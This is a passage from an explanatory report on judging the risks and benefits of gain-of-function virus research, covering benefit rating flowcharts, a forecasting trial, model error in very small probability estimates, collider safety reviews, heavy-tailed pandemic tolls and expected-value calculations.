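| Purpose of the work | Gryphon's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Influenza strains that grow better, for making vaccines | Uniquely critical, and the only way to improve production soon |
| Influenza strains that resist drugs in development | Uniquely critical for developing the drugs and getting them approved |
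| Coronaviruses that cause human-like disease in laboratory animals | Critical for studying the disease and for advanced work on vaccines and drugs |
| Coronaviruses that help explain how the viruses cross between species | Unique benefits, but other approaches may also serve |
| Influenza strains that resist drugs, as a guide to treatment advice | Useful, but other approaches may also serve |
| Animal influenza viruses that spread better or cause worse disease, as a guide to pandemic risk | Helpful, above all when a virus first emerges, but other data contribute more |

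Evans counted the results in Gryphon's full report and found that gain-of-function research was uniquely useful for 9 of the 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza and 3 of the 13 for coronaviruses. For the other 25 goals, the last factor in the chain is well below 100%. The count gives every goal the same weight, but one goal, such as faster vaccine production, could be worth more than several others together.

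The riskiest work did not always offer the greatest benefits. Research to make bird flu more transmissible was one of Gryphon's main safety concerns, but it was meant to inform judgements of pandemic risk, and other data contributed more to those judgements. Drug resistance is a harder case because it was the only trait that added much risk to pandemic influenza strains, but Gryphon also thought that companies could not develop new drugs without studying it.

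### Six questions about the maximum benefit

Greene and Casagrande wanted a method that reviewers could use without estimating every factor in the chain. They built on two kinds of argument already in the debate. One is that an option has less risk and more benefit than the alternative, so nobody needs to measure either precisely. Lipsitch and Galvani had made this argument for safer influenza studies.

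The other argument sets an upper limit on the benefit. Research on a disease cannot prevent more harm than the disease would cause, so reviewers can ask whether the project would justify its risk even if it worked perfectly. In the invented example, the virus has a 2% chance of killing 10 million people, so the limit is 200,000 expected deaths prevented. If the project's expected harm were higher than that, reviewers could reject it without debating whether agencies would use the results. Greene and Casagrande recount that the biologist Kevin Esvelt used this kind of argument against research that tries to predict which animal viruses will infect people. He held that its plausible risks outweighed even the benefit of preventing all such infections in the future.

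An upper limit also avoids disputes over who would benefit, because it is based on the assumption that the research protects everyone. Its weakness is that it can be far higher than the estimated benefit. In the example it is 400 times as high, so most projects will pass.

Greene and Casagrande turned the idea into a flowchart of six yes-or-no questions, some of which recur on different branches. Reviewers can answer them from a proposal, without predicting the results. The questions cover three subjects:

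- **Countermeasures for another disease:** The opening question is whether the researchers are studying one pathogen in order to develop a vaccine, drug or other countermeasure against a different disease. Such work gets a high rating.
- **The pathogen as a whole:** Two questions establish whether any variant circulates in people or domestic animals, has done so, or is likely to do so soon.
- **The exact variants in the study:** The remaining questions establish whether the variants that the researchers would use or create are circulating, have circulated or are likely to evolve naturally. A variant that would never arise naturally can still earn credit if it could serve as a countermeasure itself.

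The answers lead to one of five ratings, from "More certain benefits" to "Extremely uncertain benefits". If researchers use a harmless stand-in, reviewers rate the disease it represents, so a stand-in for HIV gets a higher rating than one for smallpox, which no longer circulates.

Two invented projects illustrate the highest and lowest ratings. In the first, researchers collect seasonal influenza strains from patients to study why last year's vaccine protected poorly against them. This project gets the top rating because both the pathogen and the exact variants being studied are circulating. In the second, researchers combine parts of two wildlife viruses, neither of which has infected people or livestock, to see what the result can do. This project gets the bottom rating because neither virus is expected to spread to people soon, the combination is unlikely to evolve, and it would not serve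 as a countermeasure. Greene and Casagrande would have reviewers tolerate some risk in the first project, but support the second only if very little risk remained.

The ferret experiments fall between these two. H5N1 was circulating in poultry, but the modified viruses were not, so the rating depends on whether such viruses were likely to evolve. Virologists disagreed about this, and supporters wanted the experiments partly to find out. Greene and Casagrande allow reviewers to use only data that exist before the project starts, which would count against experiments of this kind. Their questions are meant for reviewers without specialist knowledge, but in the most disputed cases reviewers need that knowledge to answer one of them.

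By the same reasoning, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists task force suggested that reconstructing the 1918 pandemic influenza virus might rate below research on today's H5N1 strains, because the 1918 strain no longer circulates and is unlikely to return unless a laboratory releases it. But the task force added that old pandemic viruses may help scientists recognise dangerous new ones. Reviewers could easily miss that benefit if they looked only at whether the 1918 strain still circulates.

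The benefit ratings also give some information about risk, because low-benefit projects tend to be riskier. An accident with a virus that is not circulating could introduce a new disease, and a paper on a variant that would never evolve could give an attacker an idea they could not get from nature. Countermeasure research is an exception, since it can get the top rating and still produce findings that someone could misuse.

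Reviewers cannot subtract expected deaths from a rating such as "More certain benefits". The scale also measures a threat's likelihood more than its size, so a mild virus that infects millions could rate above a lethal one that has not yet reached people. The questions leave out the last factor in the chain, safer alternatives, which Greene and Casagrande expect reviewers to consider separately as part of scientific merit. They discussed the method with more than a dozen people, including Kawaoka and his critic Klotz, and proposed a workshop where experts would rate sample proposals.

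### A trial of numerical forecasts

Funders could instead ask reviewers for numbers. In *Predicting Progress*, the Federation of American Scientists, a US science policy group, describes a trial of this approach that it ran with the forecasting website Metaculus in autumn 2023. It recruited 20 experts to review five proposals in the life sciences and received 19 complete reviews. Each expert saw one proposal and assumed it would receive $50 million over five years. None of the proposals was chosen for being dangerous, and the reviewers did not estimate harm.

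Each proposal had two milestones, one that its authors felt confident of reaching and one more ambitious. For each milestone, reviewers forecast the probability of success by 2031 and the scientific and social impact of success, as judged in 2032. They scored impact from 1 to 10 on a scale where each extra point means twice the impact. To show reviewers what the scores meant, the federation had asked a few other scientists to rate an average research grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Those scientists gave it about 5 for scientific impact and 3 for social impact.

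These were the mean forecasts:

| Proposal | Chance of milestone 1 | Scientific impact | Social impact | Chance of milestone 2 | Scientific impact | Social impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7.83 | 7.35 | 41% | 8.22 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 6.41 | 3.72 | 36% | 8.21 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 68% | 7.07 | 6.45 | 34% | 8.20 | 7.50 |
| 4 | 72% | 6.58 | 3.92 | 47% | 7.06 | 4.19 |
| 5 | 55% | 7.14 | 2.37 | 40% | 6.66 | 2.25 |

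The reviewers expected almost every milestone to have more scientific than social impact. In the first three proposals, the second milestone built on the first, and the reviewers thought it was about half as likely to be reached but more valuable.

The federation combined the forecasts into an expected utility. It raised 2 to the power of each score, averaged the scientific and social values for each milestone, and weighted them by the chance of success. When the second milestone includes the first, the formula is:

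Expected utility = value of milestone 1 × its chance + extra value of milestone 2 × its chance

The mean scores for proposal 2 give roughly 49 × 0.88 + 197 × 0.36 = 114. Most of the total comes from a milestone that the reviewers expected the researchers to miss. A reviewer who asked only whether the proposal would probably succeed would overlook most of its value. Proposal 1 scores about 200 and proposal 3 about 118.

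The order of proposals 4 and 5 depends on whether the milestones of proposal 4 build on each other. The federation first assumed that they did, which gives proposal 4 a score of about 50, below the score of about 61 for proposal 5, which had two independent goals. But some reviewers rated proposal 4's second milestone as less valuable than its first. If the two milestones are independent, proposal 4 scores about 76 and ranks above proposal 5. The federation's printed formula for independent goals mistakenly omits the value of reaching both, and would give proposal 5 a score of only about 34.

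The scores are hard to take literally. They imply that proposal 1 would have about nine times the expected impact of an average National Institutes of Health grant, for 25 to 50 times the money. Reviewers may have treated an 8 as a very good mark rather than as eight times the impact of a 5.

After setting aside complaints about how the proposals were written, the federation found that about two thirds of the reviewers liked the method or thought it worth pursuing. They liked judging whether a project would succeed separately from whether success would matter, because reviewers often mark down the importance of work they think will fail. They had the most trouble with social impact, and some were unsure whether to include indirect effects. Others felt that they were guessing, mainly because the proposals contained little about methods. Several noticed that researchers could meet a vaguely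 worded milestone without achieving anything important, so vague wording raises the chance of success and lowers its value.

The reviewers estimated the first factor in the chain and folded most of the rest into the impact scores. Nobody asked them how likely anyone was to act on the results or what would happen without the project. The trial had no comparison group. Different people reviewed each proposal, so some of the differences between proposals may reflect how generous or strict the reviewers were. The trial showed that scientists can produce such forecasts without training, but nobody can check the forecasts' accuracy until the 2030s. The Federation of American Scientists planned to check the impact forecasts against another panel's scores, not against lives saved or any other direct measure.

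### The importance of the question

In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), Imperiale and Casadevall doubt that anyone can forecast the value of basic research, which they argue "cannot be measured in real time". They would let the importance of the scientific question determine how much risk is acceptable. If health agencies need to know whether an animal virus could spread among mammals, then a gain-of-function experiment under safe conditions can be justified. Giving HIV a new way to spread would not be justified, because it would answer no medically important question.

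There is good reason to distrust predictions about which research will matter. Zika virus, for example, became a major threat with little or no warning from experts, and a funder that supported only research on expected threats would have neglected it. Knowledge can also be useful in ways that a milestone does not measure.

An experiment on an important question is not necessarily valuable, because it may fail to answer the question, or a safer experiment may answer it just as well. Importance mainly affects the third factor in the chain, the harm that the knowledge could avert, and has little effect on the other three. The Nuremberg Code likewise limits acceptable risk according to the importance of the problem, and has a separate rule about other methods.

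The task force of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pointed out that a safer study may also lead to unexpected discoveries, so the possibility of surprise is a reason to fund science in general. To count unforeseen benefits in favour of a risky experiment, a supporter would have to show that it is more likely than the alternative to produce valuable surprises. The task force also held that more knowledge alone cannot justify risking the lives of people outside the laboratory. Evans adds that it is reasonable to judge these experiments by their results for vaccines and surveillance, because supporters usually defend them on those grounds.

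Imperiale's position is less permissive than the 2018 article might suggest. In Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), he said researchers should ask whether an experiment addresses an important problem and whether an equivalent alternative exists. He thought the rarity of such experiments showed that the answer to "Do we really need to do this experiment?" was usually no.

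### What gain-of-function studies have delivered

The evidence that this research produces knowledge is stronger than the evidence that it produces vaccines. For *High Risk Research* (2026), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 11 publications and several official and policy reports, mostly from 2019 to 2024, and interviewed eight experts. Seven of the eight said that the research had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of them called the advances incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments for particular viruses, such as the one that causes COVID-19.

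One expert who thought it had helped said that researchers had used it to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly in cells and test whether a vaccine worked. An expert who disagreed said that developers make vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a dangerous mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a contribution. Some of the publications credited research for adding general knowledge that vaccine developers later used, while others counted only results that led directly to a product.

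The evidence is thin because seven of the 11 publications were commentaries and the experts were not a representative sample. GAO also defined the research broadly enough to include work on vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals. A success in that work is weak evidence about the value of making bird flu more contagious.

Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that the two teams behind the ferret experiments had found different mutations with similar effects in the same viral protein. Researchers now check that protein in new H5N1 strains and prioritize strains with such mutations when assessing risks and developing vaccines. Decision-makers are therefore using the results, so the second factor in the chain is not zero. Lipsitch replied that viruses in nature may evolve along other paths, and that the experiments had provided no new information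 for developing countermeasures against H5N1 in people. The Bulletin's task force noted that safer methods had already identified many of the important mutations. If so, the experiments deserve credit only for the difference they made to decisions about vaccines, and none of these sources measures that difference.

Sutton's own work is a rare example of what a safer alternative leaves out. In 2018 he proposed to test whether certain mutations would help another bird flu virus, H7N9, spread between ferrets. H7N9 had infected nearly 1,600 people since 2013 and killed about 600. After a three-year review, officials rejected the plan and allowed him to use only a weakened strain. He found that the mutations did change the virus, but he still does not know whether they would make it spread. That could be the most useful thing to know for someone deciding whether to prepare a vaccine. However,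 human infections had already died down after China began vaccinating chickens in 2017, which did not require knowing whether the mutations would make the virus spread.

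## Estimating very small probabilities of catastrophe

The worst outcomes of an experiment are usually the least likely, and the experiment's rank can depend on whether its chance of causing a pandemic is one in a thousand or one in a million. People have little practice estimating probabilities this small. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

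### What a record without accidents shows

Nobody can confirm a probability of one in a million from a track record, because the record would have to cover millions of trials. Suppose that every year of laboratory work has the same chance, p, of causing a pandemic, and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without a pandemic is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

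- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, n trials without an accident show with 95% confidence that the chance of an accident per trial is below 3/n. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the rule to dispute Fouchier's accident rate. Lowering the limit to one in a million per laboratory-year would take three million laboratory-years without an accident, and the 14 influenza facilities that Klotz counted would need more than 200,000 years to accumulate them.

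A clean record, meaning one with no pandemics, rules out the larger risks. Ten thousand laboratory-years without a pandemic would put the upper limit on the risk at 0.03% per laboratory-year. But if a pandemic would kill 10 million people, that limit allows an expected harm of up to 3,000 deaths per laboratory-year. A clean record also does little to distinguish between small probabilities. A clean record of 1,000 laboratory-years is 99.9% likely if the yearly risk is one in a million and 90% likely if it is one in 10,000, so it gives almost no reason to prefer the lower figure.

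Forecasters' track records have the same weakness, because when an unlikely event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% and a forecast of one in a million both look right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity for subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-term events unusually well. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later scored the short-term questions. Individual forecasters did worse than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The institute found no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

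People can justify a very small probability when they understand the process that produces it. Lottery operators, for example, can calculate the odds of a jackpot without observing millions of draws. Analysts of laboratory accidents similarly estimate the probability of a pandemic by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it, each of which is more likely than the pandemic itself. Their estimate is only as reliable as the argument connecting those steps.

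### Model error

Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out how much a possible mistake in the argument should change the answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the point that a safety report cannot give the probability of a catastrophe outright. It gives the probability of a catastrophe if the report's own argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

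P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand.

- If the argument is sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001
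- If the argument fails: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- Total: about 0.000001, or one in a million

The total is a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second line. Making the reported figure smaller hardly helps, as the same assumptions show for other claims:

| Risk claimed in the report | Risk after allowing for model error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
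| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million |

Model error therefore matters little for ordinary risks and swamps the estimate for very small ones.

A failure rate of one in a thousand may be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers never face retraction. They split the ways an argument can fail into three:

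- **Theory:** In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
- **Model:** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In hospitals, where a slip can kill, 1–2% of drug doses are wrong.

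P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculations are correct, because the argument is sound only if all three hold.

When a reported risk is below one in a billion, an error probably means that the true risk is higher, because nearly every other possible value is higher. For a reported risk of 50%, an error could as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Some chance of error always remains, but Ord and colleagues point out that using independent arguments can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. Even someone who thinks the paper is 90% likely to be wrong should raise the risk in the example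 to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The weakest part of the estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Retraction rates include all serious flaws, but most flaws do not hide a catastrophe. If the argument fails, a reader is left with whatever risk seemed reasonable before reading it. For an exotic physical process, that risk may be far below one in a thousand, or unknown.

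The probability of catastrophe if a safety estimate is wrong is easier to estimate for virus experiments, because pandemics happen and laboratories have accidents. Fouchier put the risk from his laboratory at less than one event in 33 billion years. Suppose a reader gives his estimate a 90% chance of being right and otherwise uses the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, a 0.01% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. The combined risk is about 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in 100,000 a year. If a pandemic would kill 10 million people, that is 100 expected deaths a year from the laboratory.

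### The collider reviews

Particle physicists have had to defend some of the smallest risk estimates ever made. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which would smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Roger Pielke, who writes on science policy, recounts that the laboratory's director convened a committee of experts in response to press reports that the collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The committee concluded that a catastrophe could be "firmly excluded".

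Black holes were one of three fears. Another was that a collision might shift empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The third was that a collision might produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the atoms around them, and eventually the whole planet, into the same kind of matter.

The main reassurance about collider safety came from cosmic rays. Natural particles have struck the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider reaches, without destroying them. The comparison is imperfect, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at great speed, while one made in a head-on collision might move slowly enough to stay nearby. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in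 space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually enter stars and make them explode. The team used the observed number of exploding stars to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of running the collider.

In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent objected that a risk limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years was not nearly low enough. With 6 billion people in the world, that limit allows an expected 120 deaths, which few people would accept for a physics experiment. Kent argued that consistency with the rules on radiation hazards would require a risk below about one in 10^15 a year, even if future generations were ignored. Ord and colleagues add that he found mistakes in the probabilities printed in different versions of the safety papers.

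Defenders of the collider could reply that 2 in a billion was not an estimate but an upper limit, the highest probability consistent with the astronomical evidence. Theory gave separate reasons to think that dangerous strangelets did not exist. The Brookhaven reviewers had at first presented such limits as sufficient reassurance, but their revised report relied on physical theory. The defenders' reply is a fair answer to the figure of 120 deaths, though it makes the safety case depend more on theory, where model error is hardest to measure.

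The astronomical argument also had a gap. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if planets were often destroyed, every observer would live on one that had survived. They corrected for this by using the Earth's formation date, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. By Kent's method, that upper limit equals 0.06 expected deaths over ten years, which is still a thousand times his standard.

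This episode gives both sides some support. The experts had missed a real flaw in a very important argument, but the flaw concealed no danger, and the new limit was lower than the old one. The argument by Dar and his colleagues also took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far more than the risk the argument was meant to bound.

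In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider in which each argument matters only if the earlier ones fail. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, but cosmic rays would then have left charged black holes trapped in the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

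Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 legal analysis, reports that Mangano spoke of a chance of catastrophe below one in 10^40 at an Oxford conference. According to the analysis, the chance of a mistake in such a number is far larger than the number. The layers of Giddings and Mangano's argument are better evidence than the figure, because a reader can judge how likely the layers are to fail together.

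Ord and colleagues also preferred the layered case, but did not think it settled whether the collider was safe. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the risk of disaster must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They knew of no argument showing that it was, and asked for further analysis by people from outside physics. The collider has since run without disaster, but by the rule of three even 15 safe years would rule out only yearly risks above 20%, and Tegmark and Bostrom's point also applies to those years.

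### Heavy tails

The size of a catastrophe can be as hard to estimate as its probability. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 outbreaks kill 100 people each and the other one kills 10 million. The average is about 10,100 deaths per outbreak, almost entirely because of the one large outbreak. Someone who studied 500 outbreaks would have a 61% chance of seeing no large one, in which case they would estimate the average at 100. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme events contribute much of the average.

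Pandemics seem to follow this pattern. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year and found an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from new influenza viruses and coronaviruses. Hardly any single year looks like that. In about 86% of years, no outbreak begins that will kill more than 800 people. The toll then climbs steeply:

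| Average time between outbreaks at least this deadly | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,400 |
| 20 years | 5.6 million |
| 100 years | 68 million |
| 1,000 years | 220 million |

Outbreaks that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of the simulated events and cause 68% of the deaths. Without them, the average would fall from 2.5 million to about 800,000 deaths a year. Madhav and colleagues gave no margin of error for the average, because the narrow one they could calculate would have made the model seem more precise than it is.

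*When models and reality clash* (2024), which the REPPARE group at the University of Leeds prepared for New Zealand's inquiry into COVID-19, argues that imagined disasters drive the average behind this estimate. It says that no respiratory pandemic in recorded history has killed hundreds of millions of people, and that the largest simulated events may have had no equal in 500 years. The estimate is also about twice the yearly death toll of tuberculosis, the deadliest endemic infection.

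The historical objection to the model is weaker than it looks. If 500 years had passed without a pandemic that killed over 100 million people, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.6% a year. The model uses that same rate, so its estimate would be the highest one consistent with the record. The record may also contain such a pandemic, because the estimates of the 1918 influenza's death toll that Madhav and colleagues used range from 87 million to 433 million when scaled to today's population.

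REPPARE's argument about medicine is stronger. Most of the people who died in 1918 probably had bacterial infections on top of influenza, and doctors can now treat those infections with antibiotics. People aged 20 to 39 also make up a large share of the simulated deaths, as they did of the real deaths in 1918, whereas COVID-19 mostly killed old people. Madhav and colleagues say that their simulations account for medical technology and vaccines, but part of the model is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how much difference these make. Antibiotics would in any case prevent fewer deaths from a virus that kills directly rather than through bacterial infections.

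A further objection is that the model leaves out laboratory accidents but counts COVID-19 as a natural outbreak, although its origin is disputed. If the virus came from a laboratory, the model counts a harm of research as part of the natural threat that research is supposed to reduce.

The average toll affects both the risk and the benefit in a comparison, since it is used to estimate the harm a laboratory pandemic would do and the harm a vaccine might avert. Reporting only the average hides how much it depends on a few extreme cases. Reporting it both with and without the largest events, here 2.5 million and 800,000, is more informative.

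### How people state small probabilities

When there are too few records to estimate from, analysts ask people for probabilities, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed several hundred members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These figures were close to those from the institute's tournament. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of extinction at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

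The researchers then asked the same members of the public again, this time giving them a list of known probabilities that ranged from a coin toss (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction dropped to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than the original answer. The median for extinction caused by AI dropped to 1 in 30 million.

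Some of this was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the lowest probability from the list, and several people again chose the lowest one left. Karger told 80,000 Hours that these respondents might be badly calibrated or might just be trying to say that the risk was very low. If they were only expressing that attitude, their answers shouldn't be read as probability estimates.

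The format may also matter, because people first answered in percentages, while the list used "1 in X". One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that everyday percentages mostly describe events that could go either way, such as elections, while "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind. Another expected the low examples on the list to have a larger effect. Both changed at once, so the survey can't separate their effects. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but nobody had tested them when Karger gave the interview. Even a much smaller effect, such as a 1,000-fold drop in experts' answers, could move an experiment from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

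People also judge the same probability differently depending on how it is written. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find "5%" less risky than "5 out of every 100 people". Counts of people may work better than percentages for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But the "1 in X" format can mislead, because some readers take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500. Using the same denominator for every risk, such as 2 in a million and 30 in a million, avoids this problem.

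Comparisons with known risks can improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

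A single good guess is weak evidence, and the experimental evidence is mixed. In three experiments on unlikely hazards, psychologists found that showing people other risks for comparison tended to reduce gross overestimates. But people still gave very different answers on a "1 in X" scale than on an "X in 100,000" scale, and the comparisons did not narrow that gap.

Asking people to estimate a very small probability may distort their estimate. The institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a pattern in which people treat very small probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. A reviewer who has never thought about a pandemic may therefore underestimate the risk, while one who has just filled in a form about it may overestimate it.

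Researchers can test ways of asking people for small probabilities on events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. The institute had begun a large experiment of this kind, and Karger said early results from a few hundred people favoured some methods over others. Those results may not carry over to a new virus, which has no base rate. Until there is better evidence, a careful analyst would ask for the same probability in two formats and treat a large gap between the answers as a warning. Asking about each link of the accident chain separately also helps, because most of the questions then involve probabilities that people have some experience with.

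### Whether any chance of extinction forbids an experiment

Pielke writes that the calculation for the Brookhaven collider was simple, because any nonzero chance of apocalypse made the expected cost infinite. If so, nobody would need to estimate small probabilities, because any experiment with some chance of ending humanity would rank below every experiment with none.

The conclusion follows only if extinction is infinitely bad. Extinction would kill the about 8 billion people now alive, so a one in a billion chance of it amounts to 8 expected deaths. Many philosophers would also count the loss of all future generations, which could make the total far larger. The total would still be finite unless the future held infinitely many people.

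Treating the harm of extinction as infinite also makes it impossible to compare risks. A one in ten chance of extinction and a one in 10^40 chance would have the same expected harm, even though the second is clearly preferable. Banning an experiment would also have infinite expected harm if the research had any chance of preventing extinction, for instance by helping to stop an unusually deadly pandemic. The experiment's expected benefit and expected harm would then both be infinite, and the difference between them would be undefined.

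Ord and colleagues argue that model error does not lead to the same problem. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way for it to do so, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to bring disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They do not cancel when someone can describe how the harm would happen. A virus that spreads between mammals could escape and start a pandemic, and not making it carries no danger of the same size, though it may mean losing some knowledge.

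Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that a larger possible harm deserves attention at a lower probability. It considers whether this would let anyone block anything by naming a big enough disaster, and answers that the problem does not arise for AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. The probabilities are also far from tiny for the disputed virus experiments, if Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates are roughly right.

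Some people avoid the problem by rounding very small probabilities down to zero, a practice that Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* examines as a guide for donors. Rounding down saves people from having to act on every remote possibility, but the cut-off is arbitrary and small risks add up. If funders ignored every risk below one in a million, they could approve 100,000 experiments that each carried a one in 2 million risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 5%. Rounding down is also unsafe when an estimate leaves out model error, because a risk estimated at one in a billion may really be one in a million.

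If an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction, the expected harm is 8,000 deaths, counting only people now alive. If reviewers judged the loss of future generations to be a thousand times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, the expected harm would be equivalent to about 8 million deaths. The experiment would then need an expected benefit of more than 8 million lives saved. Few experiments could meet that threshold, but Evans's hypothetical vaccine project, which would save an expected 9 million lives, would meet it if no safer study could deliver the vaccine.

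## Combining the estimates into a ranking

In *Risk-Benefit Assessment of Pandemic Virus Identification*, Jeyapragasan (2024) estimated the net expected value (benefit minus harm) of a whole line of research, pandemic virus identification. Scientists in this field study unknown viruses to find out which could cause a pandemic among people with no immunity to them. Supporters say health agencies could then stop those viruses from spreading from animals to people, and companies could start work on vaccines and drugs sooner. Critics fear accidents and misuse.

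### Benefit, accident and misuse in one unit

In a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jeyapragasan estimated the expected benefit and harm of identifying one virus that could cause a pandemic, using mathematical models and surveys of experts, who supplied many of the key inputs. Jeyapragasan found that identifying such a virus could save lives by making natural pandemics less likely or less deadly. But the expected deaths from accidents and misuse were substantially higher than the expected lives saved, so the net expected value was strongly negative.

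A simplified calculation of the same kind, with invented inputs, shows how the parts fit together. If the virus would kill the same number of people however the pandemic started, then:

Net lives saved = D × (n × f − a − m)

- D is the number of deaths in a pandemic, here 10 million.
- n is the chance of a natural pandemic from this virus in the next 20 years, here 1%.
- f is the fraction of natural deaths that identifying the virus would avert, here 10%.
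- a is the chance that an accident starts a pandemic. With 20 laboratory-years of work, a 0.2% chance of an infection per year and a one-in-ten chance that an infection spreads, it is about 0.4%.
- m is the chance that someone starts a pandemic deliberately, here 1%.

The experiment would save an expected 10,000 lives. It would cause an expected 140,000 deaths, 40,000 from accidents and 100,000 from misuse, for a net loss of 130,000 lives. Even if health agencies used the finding to prevent every natural pandemic from this virus, they would save only 100,000 lives, fewer than the 140,000 lost.

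D multiplies everything in the brackets, so it affects the size of the result but not its sign. If the pandemic killed 1 million people instead of 10 million, the net loss would be 13,000. This helps because the death toll has a heavy tail and is one of the hardest inputs to estimate. However, D isn't exactly the same for every pandemic, because a vaccine developed after the discovery would also protect people in a pandemic that began with an accident or an attack. If the vaccine also cut those deaths by a tenth, the net loss would shrink from 130,000 to 116,000.

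The experts whom Jeyapragasan surveyed disagreed considerably about how likely anyone was to fund vaccines and drugs against a newly identified virus, and about the potential for misuse. In the simplified calculation, funding affects f and misuse is m:

| Change to the inputs | Net lives saved |
|---|---|
| None | −130,000 |
| Identification averts half of natural deaths, not a tenth | −90,000 |
| Nobody misuses the virus | −30,000 |
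| Both changes | +10,000 |

With these inputs, someone should support the research if they are optimistic about both vaccines and the risk of misuse, and oppose it otherwise.

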